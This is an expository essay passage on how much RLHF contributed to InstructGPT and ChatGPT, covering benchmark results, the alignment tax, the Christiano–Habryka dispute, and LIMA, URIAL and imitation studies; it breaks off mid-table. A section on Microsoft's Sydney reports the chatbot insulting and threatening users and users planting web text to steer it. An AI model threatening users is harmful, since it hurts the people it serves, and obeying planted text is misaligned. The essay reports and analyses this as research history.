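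As in the summarisation work, though, the researchers didn't put the same effort into collecting more demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between the two methods. The prompts differed too. Contractors had written 89% of the prompts for SFT, while customers had written most of those for the later stages and all of those in the test. Some of the advantage may have come from training on prompts more like those in the test.

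More specific measures give a mixed picture. A chart in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* combines the three model sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information on closed tasks (lower is better) | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| True and informative answers on TruthfulQA | 22% | 21% | 41% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |

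The whole fall in made-up information came from SFT, and reinforcement learning undid part of it. SFT may have helped because the contractors' demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts they had written themselves, and a short answer has less room for invention. Reinforcement learning may have undone some of this because labellers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when they ranked answers for training, though not in the final evaluation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the whole gain came with reinforcement learning. The paper calls this gain small but significant, and its acknowledgements mention that the automatic scores had overstated it.

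### Academic instructions and customers' instructions

Other researchers were already teaching models to follow instructions without human rankings. FLAN and T0, both from 2021, are large collections of academic language tasks, each with an instruction attached. Ouyang and colleagues trained two copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, one on about a million examples from FLAN and the other on about a million from T0. Both did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the prefix. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%.

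The researchers gave two reasons. Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Academic datasets are also less varied than real users' requests.

Both reasons concern the data rather than reinforcement learning, and the SFT model's results support this. It was trained on fewer than 13,000 prompts and also beat the FLAN and T0 models, winning 70% and 73% of comparisons. The test prompts came from OpenAI's own customers, which favoured the SFT model but also made the test the right one for commercial purposes, since those customers were paying for the product.

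### Under 2% of the cost

A petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second for a whole day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 of these. SFT at full size took 4.9, and training the final InstructGPT model took 60. Together that is

$$\frac{4.9 + 60}{3640} \approx 1.8\%$$

of the computing for pretraining. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) puts the human feedback at about 20,000 hours, which would be roughly three months of full-time work for each of 40 contractors.

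Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF made models more helpful to users, "more so than a 100x model size increase". They based this on labellers preferring the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size on customers' prompts, and they limited their advice on spending to those prompts too. Labellers will often prefer a small model that attempts a task to a large one that responds with more questions, even if the large one could do the task better with the right prompt.

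Benchmarks that put several worked examples in the prompt mostly remove this advantage, because the examples make the task clear to any model. On these, the small InstructGPT scored about the same as the small GPT-3, or worse, and far below the large one:

| Benchmark, with examples in the prompt | GPT-3 1.3B | InstructGPT 1.3B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choosing a plausible continuation (% correct) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 |
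| SQuADv2: questions about a passage (F1) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic (F1) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

F1 and BLEU measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference, and higher scores are better. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* found an even wider gap when models had to remove offensive words from a sentence. InstructGPT with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the largest GPT-3. The largest InstructGPT succeeded 35.6% of the time, no better than the GPT-3 of the same size. Studies from 2022 onwards compared the gains from post-training and scale more directly.

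OpenAI suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and argued that so little computing and data could teach only a limited amount beyond pretraining. The small amount alone doesn't prove this, since 900 human comparisons had been enough for a simulated robot to learn a backflip, but the benchmark results also support OpenAI's view.

### Requests in French, Swedish and Python

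Code and languages other than English were rare in InstructGPT's training data, and the labellers generally skipped prompts that needed expertise they lacked. If the model had learned only to handle the kinds of request in that data, it should have failed on other kinds.

Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story suggestions in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story, also in French. When they made the same request in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English, though it kept calling the frog a "groda", the Swedish word. It followed the Swedish request but had not learned to reply in the same language.

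Another example prompt contains a short Python program and a question about what one of its lists is for. GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, as on an exam. InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, but not quite correctly.

These examples are the paper's best evidence that the model had learned a general skill of following instructions. However, the researchers chose the prompts to illustrate the behaviour, although they didn't select among the outputs, and they didn't measure how often it occurred. They also compared InstructGPT only with GPT-3, so the skill might have come from SFT alone. The skill was not entirely new, since GPT-3 answered the Python list question about half the time and could usually manage such tasks with more careful prompting. InstructGPT had probably learned to treat a request as something to carry out, and applied that habit to the French and Python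 it already knew from pretraining.

In the paper's English-language tests for toxic language, each model completed sentences, and an automatic tool scored their toxicity from 0 to 1. With no instruction, the largest GPT-3 and InstructGPT models scored about the same, at 0.23. An instruction to be respectful left GPT-3 at 0.23 and lowered InstructGPT to 0.20. An instruction to be as offensive as possible raised GPT-3 to 0.29 and InstructGPT to 0.40. InstructGPT responded more to both instructions, as we would expect if it had learned a general skill of following instructions. This responsiveness also makes such a model easier to misuse.

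*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, provided a better test of how RLHF affects programming ability. The researchers started with models that had extra training on Python and applied RLHF using ordinary conversations with almost no code. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic checks. RLHF made small models worse at programming and large ones better. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, beat its pre-RLHF version at every number of attempts tested, from pass@1 to pass@100.

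Training more likely elicited an existing ability than created a new one. An improvement at pass@100 can suggest a new ability, because a hundred attempts would normally bring out what the starting model could already do. But the gain was modest, and the starting model did slightly better than the trained model when its prompt included a couple of code examples.

### The alignment tax

RLHF also made models worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, and worried that a high one would tempt people to use less well-behaved models. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models on the same benchmarks as before, again with examples in the prompt:

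| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | Reinforcement learning alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last two columns differ because the final InstructGPT models kept practising on GPT-3's original training text during reinforcement learning. This added a third term to the objective, after the reward and the KL penalty:

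$$+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pre}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a piece of text from the pretraining data $D_{\mathrm{pre}}$, and the new term rewards the model for still predicting it well. The coefficient $\gamma$, which the researchers set to 27.8, controls the term's weight. Adding the term roughly doubled the training time, but it recovered most of the lost performance and made little difference to labellers' preferences.

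The researchers also tried to keep the 1.3-billion-parameter model close to what it was by strengthening the KL penalty. With penalties up to 100 times the usual strength, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts rarely require, while the pretraining text covers a much wider range.

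Some of the alignment tax may reflect the form of the answers, since a model that has learned to reply in full sentences would lose points on the DROP benchmark even when it was right. Without examples in the prompt, DROP scores fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.8 after SFT and 15.2 for the final InstructGPT model. Most of the loss disappeared when the prompt included examples, which show that the expected answer is only a few words long. Answer format can't explain the whole loss, because the model trained with reinforcement learning alone did badly even with examples.

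*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) had already shown that simple measures to make a model more helpful and honest didn't harm large models. Bai and colleagues then found that the effect of RLHF depended on the model's size. On average across seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag and tests of general knowledge, RLHF clearly hurt their small models. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and stayed level when it did. This also suggests that RLHF elicited abilities the models already had, since it helped only when the prompt didn't demonstrate the task.

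Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not use a separate SFT stage on human demonstrations or add pretraining text during reinforcement learning, so its results are better evidence of what RLHF does by itself. However, the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have made it less suitable for training its small models.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because on HellaSwag OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model got worse with reinforcement learning alone, while Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model got better. Something else in the training must matter too, perhaps the choice of prompts or the reward model. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) also suggests that the reward matters. It still found a severe tax in some models trained with PPO, compared with their SFT baseline, but reduced it by using different rewards for different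 types of request.

### The models customers used

On 27 January 2022, InstructGPT models became the default on OpenAI's API. In August 2022, OpenAI reported that customers on average preferred them to the pretrained models, but that some found their answers much less creative, a problem the company hadn't noticed from public benchmarks.

This preference is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it may seem. According to OpenAI, the models on the API learned from the same human feedback as those in the paper, but through a slightly different training method. The LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* cites OpenAI's later description of a successor, text-davinci-002. OpenAI trained that model by SFT to imitate human demonstrations and model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Only text-davinci-003 used PPO.

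## 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT and the dispute over how much RLHF contributed to its success

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 to its API customers on 28 November 2022. Two days later it opened ChatGPT to the public as a free "research preview". The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and its analysts could not recall a faster-growing consumer internet app in 20 years. Reuters reported the estimate on 1 February, along with data from the analytics firm Similarweb showing about 13 million visitors a day in January, more than double December's figure.

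It is hard to say how much of this success came from RLHF, because OpenAI had changed several things at once since GPT-3.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

One of those changes was the base model. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, built on a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-Fathom*, ran the same tests on OpenAI's successive models:

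| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 base model | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects (% correct) | 34.3 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| GSM8K: school mathematics (% correct) | 12.1 | 60.2 | 47.3 | 59.4 |
| MBPP: short programs, with examples in the prompt (% solved) | 4.6 | 67.3 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval: short programs, without examples (% solved) | 0.0 | 24.2 | 29.3 | 57.6 |
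| Toxicity of continuations (lower is better) | 15.6 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 9.6 |

OpenAI pretrained the GPT-3.5 base model on text and code. The model answered twice as many exam questions correctly as GPT-3 and solved five times as many mathematics problems. Neither post-trained version beat it on those tests.

OpenAI also trained ChatGPT on dialogue. Trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogues. To train the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked chatbot messages at random, generated alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then used the reward model to fine-tune the chatbot with PPO, and repeated the process several times.

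John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that dialogue was a better-defined task than the earlier one of completing a text in a helpful way. The earlier task had confused both the model and the people labelling its answers. People already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, he said, so the chat model ended up with a much more coherent personality. This advantage came from the choice of task, so supervised training on dialogues could have produced it too.

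OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT compared its response with InstructGPT's to a prompt about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT's response said he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT's response noted that he had died in 1506, then described what he might make of smartphones. OpenAI had trained both models on human feedback, so feedback alone doesn't explain the difference.

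The remaining changes were the chat window and the price. Anyone could now ask a question and follow up on the answer without paying or writing code.

### What the developers thought

The people who built ChatGPT didn't expect it to be a hit. GPT-4, a much stronger model, had finished training in August 2022, and Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that nobody at OpenAI was very excited about a chatbot that used a weaker model. Thirty or forty friends and family members had tested it, and he said they basically liked it, "but no one really raved about it".

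In March 2023, Jan Leike was still puzzled by ChatGPT's success. "We don't know," he told Heaven (2023) in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. The same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Schulman said the models did not differ substantially in raw ability on standard benchmarks, but ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Liam Fedus, another of the developers, said the conversational data had a big positive effect.

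Schulman gave Manke two further reasons: ChatGPT made things up a little less than earlier models, perhaps just little enough to be useful, and people showed each other how to use it.

These accounts come from people who knew the system well, but they are explanations after the fact. The obvious test would have been to offer the public the same free chat window with a model trained only by imitation, which OpenAI never did. Usability is also hard to separate from RLHF, since making a model easier to use is a large part of the training's purpose. Plain GPT-3 in a free chat window would often have answered a question with more questions. Leike himself said the team had made the model "more aligned with what humans want to do with it".

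### Christiano and Habryka disagree

RLHF had begun at OpenAI largely as safety research. Its success in a popular product was awkward for people worried about powerful AI, because research that makes AI systems more useful and profitable may also lead to dangerous ones sooner. Paul Christiano responded to this concern in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a LessWrong post about his work from 2017 to 2020.

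He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more to companies over time, but argued that the more it mattered, the more certain it was that someone would have developed it anyway. In a footnote added long afterwards, he made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress in those years by a few tenths of a percent, and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

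Christiano also thought that holding RLHF back would have had a downside, because people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by the claim about the bottom line. He replied that ChatGPT had just succeeded and that RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He had been arguing for two years that work on RLHF would remove a bottleneck to commercialisation. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, and his best guess was that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

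The scores in the table contradict his description of the difference from GPT-3, as Christiano also pointed out. But they don't refute the commercial argument, because even a much better base model might have been impossible to sell without RLHF.

Christiano thought other changes mattered more than RLHF. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to its users and made it easy to try, and most people hadn't noticed how far language models had come, so they were likely to be surprised. He expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, agreed that the main cause of the excitement was a free and convenient chat interface. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, doubted this. His small Turing tests of text-davinci-002 had produced unimpressive results, and he found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came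 out.

The dispute was hard to settle partly because it combined several questions: whether RLHF made ChatGPT much better, whether another technique would have done equally well, and whether another lab would have developed RLHF a few months later anyway. Answering one does not settle the others, and the evidence for each is different.

### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

Christiano argued that the benefit of RLHF was modest. He pointed to comparisons between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which it had trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

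Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, tested text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on nine kinds of language-understanding task, such as finding names in a text. The two performed about equally on most tasks, but text-davinci-003 was worse at classifying sentiment and at judging whether two sentences mean the same. The base model sometimes beat both. With three examples in the prompt, it correctly judged the sentiment of 97% of a sample of laptop reviews, compared with 85% for text-davinci-002 and 86% for text-davinci-003.

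A different pattern appears when the prompt has no examples. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* (2022) had the two models classify 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four labelled examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was right 91.6% of the time and text-davinci-003 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, text-davinci-003 was over 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002, and about as accurate as text-davinci-002 had been with examples. Scale supplied OpenAI with the human feedback for text-davinci-003, so it had an interest in a good result, though it also reported the model's lower score with examples.

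The programming scores fit this pattern too. On HumanEval, which Zheng and colleagues ran with no examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 solved almost twice as many problems as text-davinci-002. On MBPP, where the prompt contained three examples, its lead was only 7 points. The two tests contain different problems, so the comparison is imperfect. But Zheng and colleagues graded whatever the model wrote, so a model that could solve a problem but didn't give its answer in the expected form would have failed. Much of the apparent gain in programming may therefore come from eliciting ability the model already had.

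The difference was easier to see in open-ended writing. Scale found that text-davinci-003 could write a rhyming poem when asked, while text-davinci-002 mostly failed to. The newer model was also wordier, averaging 42 words when asked for a one-sentence summary, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022) quotes Leike as saying that the new model scored higher on human preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model.

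So text-davinci-003 was the better product for someone who types a bare request, as most ChatGPT users do. It is less certain that reinforcement learning made it better. OpenAI warned in its documentation that it generally used the best data available at the time of training, and text-davinci-003 came out months after its predecessor, so it may have been trained on better data. Commenters on Christiano's post also wondered whether OpenAI had changed the pretraining.

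A bigger problem is that text-davinci-002 had also learned from human feedback, because its SFT data included the model outputs that labellers had rated highest. One commenter argued that repeated rounds of such training should count as reinforcement learning. Another objected that this method can only copy whole answers that have already done well, while some reinforcement learning algorithms can also learn to combine a promising step from a failed attempt with a better ending. Under either definition, the comparison tests whether PPO and a reward model improve on imitating the best-rated answers, not how much worse OpenAI's models would have been without human judgments.

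### Microsoft's Sydney

Habryka thought he had found a better test in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Users learned that its internal name was Sydney and soon posted conversations in which it insulted or threatened them.

The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, suggested as an explanation that Microsoft might have licensed an advanced model from OpenAI before it had gone through RLHF, then rushed it out ahead of Google. OpenAI might not have wanted to share "the crown jewels of years of user feedback". Habryka argued that, if so, Sydney showed the result of using the next best technique, supervised training on chat transcripts, and that this result was "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

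Branwen was right about the advanced model. In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4. But neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has confirmed the part of his theory that matters for Habryka's argument. OpenAI told Heaven only that Microsoft had customised a next-generation model for search, and that it incorporated "advancements from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5", which is too vague to settle the question. Branwen noted that Microsoft's fullest description of the training didn't mention RLHF, and that a Microsoft manager who often corrected rumours about Sydney had not corrected this one. These omissions make the theory plausible but don't confirm it, since companies leave out details for many reasons.

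Even if Sydney had no RLHF, its behaviour could have other causes, such as its base model, which was different from ChatGPT's. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning seemed, but also raised what he called the scary hypothesis, that such failures are harder to remove from larger and more capable models. Schulman's recollections give this some support, since OpenAI's own methods had evidently not yet removed such failures from GPT-4 either. He told Patel that the company's first fine-tuned versions of the model used everything it had developed for its instruction-following models, including reinforcement learning, and that they were very good but sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs".

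Sydney also read web pages as it answered, and some users tried to plant text online that would steer it. If Microsoft did rely on supervised training, it may have done so badly. One commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not.

With so many differences, Sydney is weak evidence of how well careful imitation would have worked, but it exposed a weakness in Christiano's evidence. Benchmarks measure how a model does on ordinary tasks, whereas a company with a reputation to protect also has to worry about the worst thing its chatbot might say to someone provoking it. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. The toxicity scores from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with that guess. Imitating top-rated answers left toxicity at the base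 model's level of 15.0, while text-davinci-003 scored 9.6, though that comparison has the same confounders as before.

### Could OpenAI have managed without reinforcement learning?

Patel asked Schulman in 2024 whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT themselves with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Schulman wasn't sure which models the service had offered at the time, but he thought outsiders could have made something "decently close" if GPT-3.5 had been among them. A single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, he said, because a model has trouble fitting even very good answers perfectly when it may not be able to produce them itself. Outsiders would have had to let the model write answers, have people edit them, train on the results and repeat. He thought that could have come "pretty close", though it would have taken real work.

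Schulman's account partly supports both sides. He helped invent PPO, yet he thought supervised training could have nearly replaced it, which is close to what Christiano had said. But the substitute Schulman described also depends on people repeatedly correcting the model's own outputs, so it would have needed much of the same expensive human work, and he said it "looks a bit more like RL". He did not think it would be enough to collect good dialogues and imitate them once, which is the simplest reading of Christiano's proposal.

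He also thought that text-davinci-003 with a chat window would have come fairly close to ChatGPT. It was good at writing and poetry, but worse at getting facts right and knowing its own limits. This suggests that the dialogue data improved the product even after RLHF, and that OpenAI could have released something similar without that data. From 2023, controlled experiments tested more directly how much imitation can achieve.

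### Who else would have built it, and when

Even if OpenAI did need RLHF, Christiano's early work would have made little difference to the timing if someone else was about to develop the method. Christiano was confident that someone would have. He thought that Schulman, an expert in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after seeing GPT-3, would have come up with RLHF or something equally good.

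Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety, and might have dropped the idea if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialisation. He wanted to see RLHF teams at companies that Christiano's circle hadn't influenced. Among labs focused on capabilities, he knew of only Anthropic, where many staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind had also used RLHF for a dialogue model called Sparrow, announced in September 2022. But one of its senior authors was Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, so Sparrow isn't an independent example either.

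Schulman's account to Patel fits Christiano's picture better. He said he came to chat through WebGPT, a project in which a model answered questions using a web browser. His reasons were about usefulness, since people who ask questions naturally want to ask follow-ups. But OpenAI already had a working version of RLHF by then, so his account can't show how long he would have taken to develop one.

Timing may also have depended on what people thought was worth trying. TeamDay's *John Schulman* quotes him as saying that "with full hindsight", a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If the whole model could have been built years earlier, it is hard to be sure that any part of it had to appear when it did.

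### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

Christiano at first called Habryka's $10 billion figure "totally unreasonable". Habryka then explained that he put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that the total could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that the success or failure of products accounted for half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. For ChatGPT to be worth $10 billion, it would have to account for 8% to 20% of that amount, which seemed about right to him for the most successful AI product so far.

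Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was counting so broadly. An extra $10 billion would add only 2% to 5% to such a total, and he was "probably happy to agree" with that. Another commenter thought the total was too high. If four big technology companies each spent $50 billion on AI in a year, with two dollars going to equipment for every dollar of salary, each would have to employ about 55,000 people on it. The commenter guessed that all the major companies together spent closer to $50 billion, in which case $10 billion would equal a fifth of their spending.

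Having roughly agreed about the money, the two men still disagreed about its effect on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can:

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | 2% to 5% of the total | about $10 billion |
| How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka thought much of the extra money would go to companies trying to build AGI, and that each dollar there might matter three to five times as much as the average dollar. Christiano had estimated that a 2% to 5% rise in total investment would save one or two weeks. Multiplying that by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate presumably comes from his other worry, a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much more intense.

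All of these numbers are guesses about the impact of ChatGPT's release as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of that impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least 4 to 8 of the weeks he estimated. Christiano would have attributed much less to RLHF, since he thought imitation could have produced nearly the same product.

Christiano also objected that Habryka's method would assign too much credit overall. If ChatGPT is credited with $10 billion of investment, then Google's decisions, better chips and the invention of the transformer should be credited with large amounts too, and the sum could far exceed the variation to be explained. He later partly withdrew this objection because, for independent causes, the variances add up rather than the effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion,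 since $100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$.

When causes depend on each other, the credit due to each can add up to more than the whole. A commenter gave the example of two people who found a company that neither would have started alone, so each can claim full credit for it. The same may be true of ChatGPT. If it would have flopped without any one of RLHF, the GPT-3.5 base model or the free chat window, then all three were decisive, so calling RLHF decisive doesn't show that it mattered more than the other two.

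People worried about AI risk still questioned whether the research had been a mistake. One commenter argued that Christiano's work had achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and had sped up dangerous technology if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that getting something done sooner has value, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This reply is consistent with his claim of a speed-up of only days, as long as safety research needed RLHF much more than the AI industry did.

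He did concede that safety researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF for their own reasons, and spent those years on something else. His reason was that most of the safety methods he had hoped to build on RLHF, such as debate between AI systems, hadn't worked well with models like GPT-3. He had expected them to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

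## 2023 to 2024: whether imitating good answers does the same work

Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF was hard to test on ChatGPT because outsiders had no access to its base model. In 2023 they could test it on LLaMA, a family of strong base models from Meta.

### A thousand good examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompt-answer pairs, using SFT alone. They selected 750 pairs from Stack Exchange forums, Reddit stories and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an academic collection.

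Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with commercial models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Claude and 43% with GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people.

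The researchers' best evidence concerns conversation. None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a dialogue, yet the model could hold a short one. The researchers graded 45% of its replies as excellent, though it failed in 15 of 42 turns. After they retrained it with 30 added dialogues, 76% of its replies were excellent and it failed in one of 46 turns. Thirty conversations can't teach a model much about the world, so LLaMA must already have had most of what a conversation requires. In tests on a smaller LLaMA, more varied prompts and better answers both helped, but up to 16 times as many examples of the same kind did not.

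The result against text-davinci-003 doesn't show that 1,000 examples beat RLHF, because the two chatbots had different base models. LIMA also relied on human judgments of answers, though less visibly. Users had voted up the Stack Exchange answers in its training data, and the researchers picked the final version of the model by judging its answers to 50 prompts. They couldn't rely on the usual measure, how well the model predicts held-out text, because it got worse during training while LIMA's answers got better.

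### Doing it with a prompt

If post-training mostly teaches style, a chat model should differ little from its base model, and mostly in stylistic words. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, then checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Where the two models differed most, the token was usually a word like "However", "Thank" or "Remember", or part of a refusal. The differences were largest at the start of an answer.

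This method makes the models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model is always given what the chat model has written so far. After an opening such as "Thank you for asking!", an answer is the obvious continuation, but the base model would rarely have written that opening. In a 200-token answer, the two models' top choices would still differ about 45 times, and any of those differences could have sent the base model in another direction. The changes are few but may still be important, because a single different token can turn help into a refusal or make a calculation wrong.

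Lin and colleagues also tried to do without post-training altogether. Their method, URIAL, puts some general instructions and three fixed examples of questions with answers in front of the user's request, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, and ChatGPT scored their safety. These are the averages:

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Developer's post-trained version |
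|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | n/a | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

A prompt can't add knowledge to a model's parameters, so the base models must already have been capable of most of what these scores measure. But the scores measure little of a model's ability. GPT-4 scored 4.80, barely more than Llama 2 70B with the URIAL prompt, although GPT-4 solved 92% of the problems on a test of school mathematics and Llama 2 70B solved only 57%. Lin and colleagues also found that open models were weaker at mathematics and programming, and wrote that models may still need training for such tasks.

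URIAL also drew on the results of RLHF. The researchers had noticed that ChatGPT tends to answer in lists, presumably because its reward model scored lists higher, and they wrote their examples in a similar style. They took the general instructions from Llama 2's chat version. With plainly written examples and no general instructions, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18. So style made a large difference, but human feedback had already helped to identify the style people like.

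### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base model with the model after RLHF on multiple-choice exam questions. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's performance on exams came mainly from pretraining. The comparison excluded essays, and its prompts contained worked examples, so it doesn't measure whatever RLHF adds when a user asks a question without examples.

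On TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite misconceptions, GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it did much better. OpenAI hadn't checked whether these questions appeared in the RLHF data. Even if the gain is real, it doesn't require new knowledge, since a base model may have learned the correct answer and still repeat the popular mistake.

Post-training also worsened GPT-4's calibration on a sample of exam questions. A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. The base model was well calibrated, and the finished model was much less so. OpenAI doesn't say which stage of post-training caused this, but the ideal solution of the RLHF objective suggests how RLHF could have. Suppose the base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 60% and is right on 60% of such questions. If a reward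 model scores that answer 1 point above the alternatives, and $\beta$ is 0.2, training raises its probability to over 99%. The model picks the same answer as before and is still right 60% of the time, but its probabilities no longer show how likely it is to be right.

### Copying ChatGPT's manner

Crowd workers and GPT-4 rated LIMA and URIAL highly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed that such ratings can be misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of data, largely ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Many people then believed that such cheap imitations had nearly caught up with ChatGPT, and the first results seemed to support this view. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

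However, the copies did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, on tests of factual knowledge, exam questions and programming. They had learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA wrote a list 13% of the time and the copy did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT when asked again. In one example, the copy explained the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

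Copying worked better on a narrow task. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, similar to those in a test called Natural Questions, and trained LLaMA on them. ChatGPT itself answered 31% of the test correctly:

| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
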